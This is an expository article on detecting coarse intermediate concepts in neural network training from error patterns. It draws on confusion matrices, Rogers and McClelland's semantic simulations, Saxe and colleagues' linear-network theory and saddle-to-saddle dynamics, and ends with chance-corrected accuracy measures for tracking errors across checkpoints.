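# Detecting Coarse Intermediate Concepts in Neural Network Training from Error Patterns

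## What a coarse concept is and why errors might reveal it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Suppose the labels are dog, cat, car and truck, and a researcher stops the training partway and tests the network on 100 new pictures of each. The table below gives invented counts, with a row for each true class and a column for each answer.

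| True class | dog | cat | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 52 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| cat | 44 | 49 | 4 | 3 |
| car | 3 | 2 | 58 | 37 |
| truck | 2 | 4 | 40 | 54 |

The network labels only 213 of the 400 pictures correctly, but 162 of its 187 mistakes confuse the two animals or the two vehicles. It therefore gets the group, animal or vehicle, right for 375 pictures. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong labels, only about a third of them would fall within the right group, because only one of the three wrong labels for each picture is in that group.

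The table may show that the network has learned to tell animals from vehicles but not yet dogs from cats. A coarse concept is a distinction like this one, between groups of classes, that a network makes before or without telling apart the classes within a group. The four labels are the fine classes, and a wrong answer in the right group, such as cat for dog, is a within-group error. Nobody gave the network the label "animal", so if the conclusion holds, the network's errors offer an easy way to detect a category it learned without that label. How well the table supports the conclusion depends on what exactly the conclusion is taken to mean.

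### Basic terms

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each signal from the previous layer by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results, and turns the sum into an activation that it sends on. Training usually begins with small random weights. The learning algorithm presents an example, compares the network's output with the correct one, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the difference. An epoch is one pass through all the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training, so researchers can use a series of checkpoints to test the network at different stages.

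The table above is a confusion matrix, which shows how often the network gave each answer for each true class. Correct answers are on the diagonal, and mistakes are in the other cells.

A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in that layer. In the simplest scheme, each unit stands for one thing, so eight units can represent eight things. Networks mostly learn distributed representations instead, in which each concept is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Eight units that can each be on or off can form 256 patterns. The drawback is that there may be no single unit for "animal", even in a network that separates animals from vehicles perfectly.

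Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what information a layer's activations contain. They record the activations for many pictures, label each picture as animal or vehicle, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that puts the two groups on opposite sides of a threshold. If the sum also separates pictures not used in the fitting, the distinction can be read linearly from the layer's activations.

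The philosopher Tim Räz takes a modest view of concepts in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), tying them to abilities and requiring neither consciousness nor mental states. He separates a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which for a network includes some relations to other concepts (a cat is an animal, and usually has fur and four legs). A network that sorts pictures into animals and vehicles shows that it grasps these concepts' extensions, at least for those pictures, but this tells us rather little about whether it grasps their meaning.

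### Three claims, and the evidence each needs

The weakest claim about the four-label network is that its errors fall within groups, which describes only its behaviour. The evidence for it is a confusion matrix from pictures outside the training set, with enough mistakes to rule out luck and a baseline for comparison. Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, show how much structure such a matrix can hold. Their algorithm builds a tree of classes using only the number of times a classifier mistakes each class for each other class. They applied it to well-known networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, and judged the resulting hierarchies surprisingly good. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including dogs, cats, automobiles and trucks. Each class has 6,000 images, exactly 1,000 of them in the test set, so no label gains an advantage from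 being common (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). But the tree describes only a classifier's output. An algorithm that compared pictures pixel by pixel and had no layers would also have a confusion matrix, and might well mix up cats and dogs.

A stronger, representational claim is that the activity dogs and cats produce in some layer of the network differs from the activity cars and trucks produce. Grouped errors guarantee a difference of this kind only in the four output units taken together. They do not guarantee that it exists in any earlier layer, or that the network represents it as a single distinction. A dog detector and a cat detector that both respond to fur would produce the same error table as a network with one pattern for all animals. Testing this claim therefore requires measuring the layers themselves, either with a probe or by comparing the distances between activity patterns.

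*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) gives direct evidence that such separations exist and come early in convolutional networks, which scan a picture with many small filters. The networks' confusions followed a hierarchy of classes, and their early layers developed feature detectors that separated the high-level groups quite well after only a few epochs. This separation is the counterpart of the table in the network's internal representations, and it is the strongest reason to think that a table like this one can reflect a real separation inside the network.

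The separation a researcher finds may still not be the one she has in mind. To fit a probe, she must define "animal" by a set of examples, and the animals in them may share other features, such as grass in the background. Räz treats this as a version of an old philosophical problem about reference, that examples alone cannot fix what a word refers to. He discusses a scene-recognition network that, according to an earlier study, acquired an "airplane" detector while learning to classify airfields and hangars. That detector may respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars rather than to airplanes as people understand them. A linear probe is also limited to distinctions that a weighted sum can pick out.

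The causal claim is that the network uses the separation to reach its answers. A probe cannot establish this, because a layer can carry information that later layers don't use, so testing the claim requires an intervention. Suppose a researcher has found the direction in a layer's activity along which animals and vehicles differ. She gives the network a picture of a dog, shifts the layer's activity along that direction to the vehicle side, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes to car or truck, the later layers depend on that direction. If the answer stays dog, they did not use the separation, at least for this picture, even though a probe could detect it. Even if the answer changes, the label "animal" remains uncertain, since the direction might represent "furry" instead.

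Alsallakh and colleagues also report that networks designed around the class hierarchy learn faster and overfit less, meaning they depend less on chance features of the training examples. This bears on the causal claim only indirectly, because it is evidence that the hierarchy helps when an engineer builds it in. An ordinary network might separate the groups without using them in the same way.

### Coarse, partly formed, and formed in a stage

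"The network has a half-formed concept of animal" runs together three things that can each be true without the others.

A concept is coarse if it groups together several of the labels a network has to tell apart, so "dog" would be a coarse concept in a network that had to name breeds. The sign of a coarse concept is that the network distinguishes well between groups but poorly within them. In the invented table, the network labels pictures of dogs as dog 52 times and cat 41 times, and pictures of cats as cat 49 times and dog 44 times, which is only slightly better than guessing between the two. It separates cars from trucks a little better.

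Whether a concept is partly formed is a matter of degree and of time. In the table, the distinction between animals and vehicles is almost fully formed, since 94 per cent of the answers put the picture in the correct group, but the distinction between dog and cat is only half-formed. A network that got the group right for 70 per cent of its pictures and guessed within the groups would have a concept that was both coarse and incomplete. A single matrix cannot show that a concept is still developing, because a network too small for the task might produce exactly this table at the end of its training and never improve on it. Calling a concept partly formed therefore requires later checkpoints for comparison.

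A stage is a stronger notion still, because it requires a period of stable behaviour separated from the next by a comparatively fast change. If accuracy on the groups climbed steadily from 50 to 94 per cent over the whole of training while accuracy within the groups trailed behind, every checkpoint after the first few would show grouped errors, but there would be no stage. To find a stage, a researcher needs checkpoints close enough together to show a plateau and the rise that ends it. With only one checkpoint before the rise and one after, the researcher couldn't tell a sudden jump from a steady climb.

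### Rumelhart's network and the simulations of Rogers and McClelland

Researchers inferred categories from errors before image classifiers existed. In the 1970s the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington studied patients with what is now called semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are. They lost specific facts before general ones, and she suggested that children acquire the same knowledge in the opposite order. The mistakes of a later patient, J. L., show the pattern. Looking at drawings of birds in September 1991, he called an eagle a duck and an ostrich a swan. By March 1993 he called the eagle a horse and the swan just an animal. His answers were almost always animals, though he once called a peacock a vehicle.

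Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, trace the network model of the same idea back to Ross Quillian. In the 1960s Quillian proposed that people store knowledge as a tree, with "canary" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". David Rumelhart, a psychologist who helped develop the standard training algorithm for neural networks, then asked whether a network could learn the content of such a tree without containing one. His network has eight input units for items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish, salmon) and four for relations ("is a", "is", "can", "has"). Given "canary" and "can", it must switch on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" among its 36 output units and leave the others off. All the information the network receives about an item passes through a layer of eight units between the item inputs and the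 rest of the network.

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland studied this network in work published in 2003 and 2004. They stopped the training at intervals and recorded the activity of the eight middle units for each item. After 50 epochs all eight patterns were nearly the same. By epoch 100 the plants had separated from the animals, but the patterns within each group were still haphazard. The oak's pattern, for example, was closer to the rose's than to the pine's. By epoch 150 the birds had separated from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and the individual items separated after that. This is progressive differentiation, learning in which broad distinctions appear first and later split into finer ones. The patterns changed continuously, but slowly in some periods and fairly rapidly in between.

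The broad split comes first because of how weight changes add up. At the start, all the animals produce nearly the same pattern, so a change that helps the network answer "move" for the canary helps equally for the salmon, and such changes accumulate. A change that helps it answer "fly" for the canary makes its answer for the salmon worse, and the next presentation of the salmon largely undoes it. The network can use what distinguishes birds from fish only once the two have begun to differ in the middle layer. Frequency does not explain the order, since three items are yellow and only two have wings, yet the network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow. This is because wings go together with feathers and flight, while yellow goes together with little else. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in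 deep neural networks*, later derived the sequence exactly for a simplified network.

Some of the network's errors followed directly from its coarse concepts. Partway through training it began to answer that the pine has leaves, and later it stopped. Most of the plants it was trained on do have leaves, and while the network treated the plants alike, it gave the pine leaves too. The error appeared with the broad category and disappeared when the category split, a link between error and concept that the dog-and-cat table only suggests. Rogers and McClelland also damaged the trained network by adding random noise to the weights leading into the middle layer. As the noise increased, the network lost specific names first and the most general ones last, much as J. L. had. This blunt intervention shows that the answers depend on the layer, but that was all but guaranteed in this network because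 every path from an item to an answer passes through that layer. There is no such guarantee in an image classifier with many layers and thousands of units.

A larger simulation by the same two researchers shows the risk of inferring categories directly from a network's answers. It had 21 items, and the dog appeared eight times as often as any other land animal. Names at the middle level of generality, such as "bird" and "tree", were also more frequent than broader or narrower ones. The middle layer again separated plants from animals first. But the network mastered the frequent middle-level names first, and for a while it called other animals, including the goat, dogs. Someone who saw only the answers would have found errors within the right group and would have been right to conclude that the network separated animals from plants, but could easily have missed that the choice of "dog" depended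 heavily on how often dogs appeared.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to pictures. Gureckis, in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition (2003)*, points out that the features in the original model were largely hand-coded, and revisits it with networks that work from raw pixels. Jones and McClelland add that the task was purpose-built, and recall critics who denied that real semantic knowledge could come from statistical structure alone. The source of the grouping also differs, which matters for inferring concepts from errors. In Rumelhart's network each item has its own input unit, so the pine starts out no more like the oak than like the salmon, and the grouping can come only from the properties that the network must learn to produce. When a network instead learns to classify pictures under four separate labels, "dog" has no more in common with "cat" than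 with "truck" as a target, so the grouping has to come from the pictures. The errors may then reflect a category that the network has formed, or merely that dogs and cats look alike.

### The order of work

A researcher who wants to infer a coarse concept from errors should therefore write down, before seeing any errors, which ones the concept would produce and which it would not. Ten classes can be split into two groups in 511 ways, so anyone who looks at the errors first will probably find a split that seems meaningful. Next, she records the errors at many checkpoints and scores how strongly they cluster. She then checks rival explanations, especially common labels and similar pictures, before trying to date when the concept appeared, because it may not exist. If the grouping survives these checks, the series of checkpoints can show whether it appeared in a distinct stage or gradually.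 She looks inside the network last, when she knows which distinction to probe for and at which checkpoints.

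## Predicting the errors that a coarse stage should produce

To predict a network's errors, a researcher needs a theory of which distinctions the network learns first. The most exact one comes from Saxe and colleagues, who analysed a network simple enough to solve on paper. Their solution predicts the network's output for every item and property at every moment of training, including its errors.

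### The network and its modes

The network takes an item as input and outputs a score for each property on a list. It has one hidden layer between input and output, made of linear units that pass on their weighted sums unchanged. The connections into the hidden layer form a matrix W₁ and the connections out of it a matrix W₂, so an input x produces the output W₂W₁x. Since W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, a network without the hidden layer could compute the same outputs. But the hidden layer changes how the network learns, because the weights in each matrix grow at a rate that depends on the size of the weights in the other.

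A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A table of these four items and seven properties, with a 1 where an item has a property and a 0 where it doesn't, has 28 entries, twelve of them 1. Saxe and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units on a table of this form.

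Singular value decomposition rewrites such a table as a sum of modes. Each mode links one pattern over the items to one pattern over the properties, and its strength s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. The example has four modes.

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | √7 |
| animal–plant | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | √3 |
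| canary–salmon | 1/√2 | −1/√2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| oak–rose | 0 | 0 | 1/√2 | −1/√2 | 1 |

The strengths come from counting shared properties. The canary has three properties and shares two of them with the salmon, one with the oak and one with the rose. Adding these four numbers gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, the square of the common mode's strength. Subtracting the plants' numbers instead gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, the square of the animal–plant mode's strength. Subtracting only the salmon's number from the canary's gives 3 − 2 = 1, the square of the canary–salmon mode's strength. The animal–plant distinction is stronger than the canary–salmon distinction because more of the table depends on it.

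### The learning curve of a mode

If training starts from small random weights, the modes grow almost independently, so it is enough to follow one of them. Let c and d be the strengths with which W₁ and W₂ carry the mode. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes them at the rates

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

where t counts epochs and the constant τ is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of examples. Each rate multiplies the error that remains, s − cd, by the strength of the mode in the other matrix. If c and d start out equal they stay equal, and the strength of the mode in the whole network, a = cd, follows

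τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, which looks like no progress at all for a long time. It then rises quickly and levels off as it approaches s. Integrating from the starting strength a₀ gives the time the mode needs to reach any strength a:

t = (τ/2s) ln[ a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a)) ]

Solving this for a gives the S-shaped, or sigmoidal, learning curve:

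a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The half-time, when the mode has reached half its final strength, follows from setting a = s/2. Then a and s − a are equal and cancel in the logarithm, which leaves

half-time = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

The half-time depends on the starting strength only through a logarithm, but s divides the whole expression, so the network learns modes with larger s first. If every mode starts at a₀ = 0.001, the half-times are 1.49τ for the common mode, 2.15τ for the animal–plant mode and 3.45τ for the canary–salmon and oak–rose modes.

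### The salmon that flies

The output for "flies" is the sum of what each mode contributes. Because only the canary flies, a mode's contribution to an item's output is the canary's entry in that mode, times the item's entry, times the fraction of the mode that the network has learned. For the salmon, the common mode contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 when fully learned, the animal–plant mode another 0.25, and the canary–salmon mode −0.5. The total reaches the correct value of zero only once the network has learned all three.

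If the starting weights are small enough, each mode is complete before the next one begins, and the outputs for "flies" move through these values:

| Modes learned | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Squared error, whole table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| common | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| common, animal–plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

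A network that has learned only the common mode gives every item the average of the four. This is the optimal constant solution, the best answer for a network that ignores its input. Once the network has also learned the animal–plant mode, it gives both the salmon and the canary the average for animals. Saxe and colleagues call such temporary errors illusory correlations and compare them to children's belief that worms have bones, which nobody can have taught them. Rumelhart's network made the same kind of error when it briefly gave the pine leaves.

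Gradient descent reduces the total error over all items and properties, so it can push a correct answer in the wrong direction. While the salmon's score for flying climbs from 0.25 to 0.5, the squared error of the whole table falls from 5 to 2, the lowest value that any sum of two modes can reach.

A network in the coarse stage should therefore give scores near 0.5 to four false statements: the salmon flies, the canary swims, the oak has petals and the rose has bark. Its scores for errors across groups, such as an oak that flies, should be near zero, and its answers about moving and having roots should already be right. As the network enters this stage, the salmon's score for flying rises while the oak's falls. These two scores would not move in opposite directions if the network were merely learning everything slowly.

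The clean values hold only in an ideal limit. With a₀ = 0.001, the salmon's score peaks at about 2.6τ, when the network has learned almost all of the common mode, 82 per cent of the animal–plant mode and 15 per cent of the canary–salmon mode. The outputs for "flies" are then 0.53 for the canary, 0.38 for the salmon and 0.04 for the oak and the rose. Earlier, the oak's score reaches only about 0.15 instead of 0.25. The modes overlap because the canary–salmon mode takes 2.2τ to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its strength, and its half-time is only 1.3τ later than that of the animal–plant mode.

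Smaller starting weights widen the gap between the half-times, but only logarithmically, and they don't slow the rises. The salmon's score peaks at 0.30 when a₀ = 0.01 and at 0.43 when a₀ = 0.0001. The peak approaches 0.5 as a₀ shrinks but never reaches it, so a researcher has to record the scores themselves, because she would miss the error if she counted only scores above 0.5 as answers.

### Why a one-layer network never makes this error

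Suppose a single matrix connects the items directly to the properties. The strength b of a mode in this network obeys τ db/dt = s − b. No second matrix multiplies the rate, so nothing delays the start, and from zero weights the solution is

b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

The fraction learned, 1 − e^(−t/τ), does not depend on a mode's strength, so every mode is half learned at t = τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ. The salmon's score for flying is this fraction times (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5), which is zero throughout, and the canary's score rises towards 1 without dipping. With small random starting weights the scores begin slightly off zero, but each still moves in one direction until it reaches its final value. Saxe and colleagues prove this for any table of items and properties, provided the inputs are uncorrelated.

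Both networks can represent the four items perfectly and end with the same answers. The temporary error during training comes from the hidden layer, because multiplying two weight matrices makes the network learn stronger patterns in the data sooner than weaker ones. At least in this setting, the error is evidence about how the network learns as well as about the data.

### When the coarse distinction does not come first

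The network learns stronger modes sooner, whether or not they correspond to broad categories, and the data determine which modes are strong. Saxe and colleagues define a category's coherence as the strength of its mode, so the half-time formula implies that the network learns more coherent categories sooner.

In one broad class of data, the learning order always runs from coarse to fine. Each property in such data starts with a random value at the root of a family tree and passes down the branches to the items, with a small chance of flipping at every step. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore share more properties than distant relatives do. Saxe and colleagues show that distinctions in this data always get weaker from the top of the tree to the bottom. When each fork has many branches, the time needed to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of categories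 on it.

Other data reverse the order. Suppose a dataset contains two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.6 to the other item of its kind, and animals have a similarity of 0 to plants. The order then depends on the similarity between birds and fish, which is also the similarity between trees and flowers. If it is 0.3, the counting rule used above gives squared strengths of 2.2 for animal–plant, 1.0 for bird–fish and 0.4 for telling the two birds apart. If it is −0.3, so that birds tend to lack the features fish have, the first two values swap and the network learns bird–fish before animal–plant. The network can even learn the finest distinctions first. If each item has a similarity of −0.3 to the other item of its kind and 0 to everything else, the squared strength is 1.3 for individual items and 0.7 for both broader levels.

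The errors depend on the order in which the network learns the levels. A network that had learned only the middle level would give the canary's own label a score of 0.25 for either bird, 0 for the plants and −0.25 for the fish. It would be more likely to mistake a rose for a canary than to mistake a salmon for one. Someone who looked only for errors within the animal group would find the opposite of what they expected, even though the network had learned good categories.

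Adding a single property can also rearrange the modes. Saxe and colleagues add to the four original items a property, such as a bright colour, that the canary and the rose share. The animal–plant mode keeps its strength of √3, but two new modes replace the canary–salmon and oak–rose modes. One separates bright items from dull ones, and the other separates the canary and the oak from the salmon and the rose. Just before the network learns the last and weakest mode, the calculated scores for "flies" are 0.75 for the canary, −0.25 for the oak, and 0.25 for both the salmon and the rose. The rose therefore scores as high as the salmon, even though the salmon's properties have not changed. A prediction made from a plausible tree may therefore fail where one made from the actual table would have succeeded.

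Some categories are too weak for the network to find at all. Suppose a category of K_o items and K_f properties lies hidden among N_o items and N_f properties. Inside it each item has each property with probability p, and outside it with a lower probability q. Saxe and colleagues show that learning depends on a single quantity,

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

At C ≤ 1 the network learns nothing about the category. They call this threshold permissive, and point out that a category of 40 items and 40 properties, in a set of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, passes it when the first factor equals 1. But C is then only about 1.26, and by their formula the pattern the network extracts would correlate with the true category at less than 0.5. Near the threshold, a researcher should expect blurred groups of errors even if the category is real.

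### The assumptions, and what changes for pictures

The exact solution depends on linear units, uncorrelated inputs and a low learning rate. It also requires starting weights that are small, about equally strong in both matrices, and free of links between modes. Small random weights approximately satisfy these starting conditions. Saxe and colleagues warn that learning may be quite different in a network that has already learned something about the task, because such a network violates the conditions, so the half-time formula should not be applied to fine-tuning a pretrained network.

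For an image classifier, the most important assumption is that the inputs are uncorrelated. The labels are separate, so any grouping has to come from the images. If the images were uncorrelated too, all the modes would have the same strength, the network would learn them together, and there would be no coarse stage to detect.

Suppose each class has one picture. Each picture has an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the other picture in its group, and 0.2 with each picture in the other group. The squared strengths of the modes are then proportional to 2.0 for the common mode, 1.2 for animal–vehicle, and 0.4 each for dog–cat and car–truck. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* extends the learning curve to correlated inputs like these and shows that the correlations change the value at which a mode settles but not how fast a two-matrix network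 learns it. For a picture of a dog, the scores for the labels dog, cat, car and truck therefore pass through the same sequence as before: 0.25 each, then 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, then 1, 0, 0 and 0.

However, the contrast with the one-layer network no longer holds when inputs are correlated. A single matrix then learns each mode at a rate proportional to how much the inputs vary along it, here 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, so it too learns the broad distinction first. With these numbers, the score for "cat" on a picture of a dog rises to 0.23 and then falls back to zero. At the peak, the other scores are 0.60 for dog and 0.04 each for car and truck. This error appears even though the network has no hidden layer in which to form a category. Since similarity between pictures can be enough to make an image classifier temporarily confuse dogs and cats, that confusion is weaker evidence of a coarse concept than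 the item network's error of predicting that a salmon can fly.

### From linear networks to nonlinear ones

Practical networks have nonlinear units, and most recent work on extending the theory to them starts from saddles. If we picture the error as the height of a landscape over all possible weights, a saddle is a level point from which at least one direction leads down. Training slows almost to a halt near a saddle and speeds up again once the weights have moved far enough downhill.

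The plateaus of the linear network are of this kind. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that between two learning episodes the network's output contains the strongest modes in full and none of the others, and that this state is a saddle. If the modes start at a small size ρ, a mode of strength s appears at a time of about ln(1/ρ)/(2s), which agrees with the half-time formula when a₀ is very small. For the four items, these times are 0.19, 0.29 and 0.50 in units of ln(1/ρ). The plateaus lengthen in proportion to ln(1/ρ), while the transitions between saddles take about the same time however small ρ is.

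Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, generalize this picture to cover layers made of ordinary units, of the small filters in a convolutional network, or of attention heads, the components a transformer uses to relate different parts of its input. They prove that any point where a narrow network stops learning has counterparts in a wider one, where the wider network computes the same thing with some of its units redundant. These counterparts are usually saddles. Zhang and colleagues also prove that redundancy persists during training. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical changes and stay identical. A wide network can therefore spend a while near a saddle where it behaves like a network with one unit, then leave and behave like a network with two.

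A simple solution here is one that needs few units, and it need not separate broad categories. In a linear network, each effective unit adds a mode, so simple solutions capture broad categories when the data make broad distinctions strong. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, an effective unit adds a bend to the function the network computes. The theorems do not establish whether an early solution with few bends separates animals from vehicles, because that depends on the pictures.

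Plateaus can also have a source other than the data. In linear networks, Zhang and colleagues trace them to differences in strength between modes. If the starting weights have size ε, then when the weights along the strongest mode reach order one, the rest are still of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. For the common and animal–plant modes and ε = 0.001, that is roughly 0.09, so the modes do separate, but far from perfectly. In a simplified attention layer, the plateaus come instead from differences between units. Growth there is so self-reinforcing that the unit with the largest starting weights grows much faster than the others, even if the data favour no particular direction.

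Simulations supported this. When Zhang and colleagues gave all modes the same strength, the linear network kept only its initial plateau, while the attention layer's plateaus became shorter but did not disappear. Adding attention heads shortened them further, whereas widening the linear network made little difference. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus in both networks, although with intermediate starting weights they still learned simpler solutions first.

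A plateau with grouped errors may therefore be partly due to the random starting weights. Training the same network from several starts helps check this, since an order that comes from the data should recur. The trained weights can also help distinguish the two causes. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Zhang and colleagues show that differences in the data leave many units sharing a few patterns, while differences in the starting weights leave a few units with large weights and the rest near zero.

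Some quite ordinary networks are exceptions. Networks with large random starting weights generally do not pass near the saddles during training. Two-layer networks of tanh units, whose output flattens smoothly at both ends, begin training as linear networks do but probably do not then move from saddle to saddle. Although the results about saddles and redundant units hold at any depth, the analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture for deeper ones.

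Other work fills in parts of the picture:

- *Hierarchical data.* *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) models a ReLU network as a linear one with explicit gates that switch units on and off. When the gating is simple, the equations closely describe how the ReLU network learns the same task. The study applies the method to items in a hierarchy whose properties vary somewhat with context, which is nearer to the canary and the salmon than most of this literature.
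- *Deep ReLU networks.* Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study how training leaves the saddle at zero weights. Along the best escape route, the strongest mode in the weights of layer ℓ exceeds every other by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4). This guarantees a factor of only 2 at the sixteenth layer, and the authors suggest, without proving it, that a sequence of further saddles follows.
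- *Attention.* *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that in a small attention model with small starting weights, the other weights organise themselves around a single pattern first, while the attention weights hardly move. The earliest errors of such a model should then reflect what it can learn without attention.

For deeper nonlinear networks, nobody has yet proved that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists this as an open problem, with formal results only in settings such as linear networks and two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, also says that the connection between these dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads is not fully established in realistic transformers. For an image classifier of practical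 size, the half-time formula is therefore better suited to predicting the order in which errors should appear and disappear than the epochs when they will.

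## Recording errors across checkpoints and finding groups in them

To test a prediction about the order in which errors appear and disappear, a researcher needs a record of the errors at many points in training. Making the record takes little work while the network trains, but reconstructing it afterwards usually means training the network again.

### What to record

The test pictures should be ones the network never trains on, the same at every checkpoint and equally many for each class. As the network memorises its training pictures, it makes too few errors on them to study. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, trained an image transformer on CIFAR-100 (60,000 small pictures in 100 classes) until it labelled almost all its training pictures correctly, and the few errors left were barely interpretable. Late checkpoints are also worth keeping, because new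 errors can appear in them. *ConfusionFlow* (2019), which presents a tool for tracking confusion between each pair of classes through training, describes a network that began to label some tractors and buses as rockets when it trained for too long.

Early checkpoints need to be close together, and the epoch is a poor unit for spacing them because its length depends on the dataset. One epoch is about 1.2 million pictures on ImageNet and 50,000 on CIFAR-100, or 49 weight updates in batches of 1,024. It is better to count updates and save the network after, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80 of them. Fröhlich and colleagues advise small gaps while accuracy is rising quickly and larger ones later. If a curve jumps between two checkpoints, the researcher can restart from the earlier one and save more often.

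She also needs several training runs with different starting weights and picture orders, because both affect the early errors. When Fröhlich and colleagues used the same starting weights and changed only the order of the pictures, two of the network's three most common answers after one epoch changed from "sea" and "possum" to "road" and "bear". The third, "computer keyboard", stayed the same.

Finally, she should save the full list of output probabilities for every picture as well as the top answer. Suppose two networks see the same picture of a dog and both give "dog" a probability of 0.48. The first gives "cat" 0.46 and the two vehicles 0.03 each, while the second divides the remainder about equally among the three wrong labels. A confusion matrix records the same correct answer for both, although only the first network gives the vehicles very little probability.

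Adding the probabilities within each group shows this. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) does so for the same four CIFAR-10 classes used here, with an extra layer that sums dog and cat into animals and car and truck into vehicles. The group with the highest total may not contain the top answer. If the probabilities are 0.40 for dog, 0 for cat and 0.30 for each vehicle, the top answer is dog, an animal, but vehicles have the higher total, 0.60. The measures below use the group of the top answer, and a researcher who uses sums instead should say so.

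### Scoring the errors

Suppose there are N classes in equal groups of g, with equally many test pictures in each class. Fine accuracy, F, is the fraction of pictures that get the right label. Group accuracy, G, is the fraction that get a label from the right group. The within-group share, w, is the fraction of all errors that are within-group errors. A picture lands in the right group either because its label is right or because the error stays in the group, so

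G = F + (1 − F)w.

Since w cannot be negative, group accuracy can never be lower than fine accuracy. Higher group accuracy at every checkpoint therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the groups. A network that guesses at random among the four labels gets the group right 50 per cent of the time and the label right only 25 per cent of the time.

The chance level of the within-group share depends on the number of classes, N, and the group size, g. Of the N − 1 wrong labels for a picture, g − 1 are in the right group, so evenly spread errors give a share of (g − 1)/(N − 1). That is one third for the four-class example, 49 per cent for 100 classes in two groups of 50, and 4 per cent for 100 classes in 20 groups of five. A share of 50 per cent would therefore be far above chance for the groups of five but about what chance would give for the groups of 50.

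To compare the two accuracies fairly, each has to be rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

F* = (F − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

G* = (G − g/N) / (1 − g/N)

If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, these corrected accuracies are equal. The proof takes three lines. An error then leaves the group with probability (N − g)/(N − 1), so

1 − G = (1 − F)(N − g)/(N − 1).

Rearranging the definitions gives F* = 1 − (1 − F)N/(N − 1) and G* = 1 − (1 − G)N/(N − g). Substituting the expression for 1 − G into the formula for G* cancels N − g and leaves

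G* = 1 − (1 − F)N/(N − 1) = F*.

Any gap between the corrected accuracies therefore comes from errors that favour or avoid the right group. For an arbitrary share w the same algebra gives

G* − F* = (1 − F) × N/(N − g) × [w − (g − 1)/(N − 1)].

The difference is proportional to the error rate times the excess of the within-group share over chance. It measures coarse knowledge beyond what the network's fine accuracy would imply. A network that ignores the picture and always answers "dog" scores zero on both corrected measures, as long as the classes are balanced and the groups are equal in size.

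The table below shows this calculation for 100 dog pictures at two checkpoints. The rows for the other three classes follow the same pattern, so the figures hold for the whole matrix.

| Measure | Guessing | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: dog, cat, car, truck | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 45, 45, 5, 5 | 84, 12, 2, 2 |
| Fine accuracy | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Group accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
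| Within-group share of errors | 33% | 82% | 75% |
| Corrected fine accuracy | 0 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Corrected group accuracy | 0 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

At the early checkpoint, the network separates the groups well but guesses between dog and cat. Its difference is 0.53, compared with 0.67 for a network that separates the groups perfectly and guesses within them. At the later checkpoint, it separates the groups even better, but the within-group share of errors has fallen from 82 to 75 per cent because errors within groups fell proportionally more (from 45 to 12) than errors across groups (from 10 to 4). Plotting only the share would therefore make it look as if the network was losing the coarse concept.

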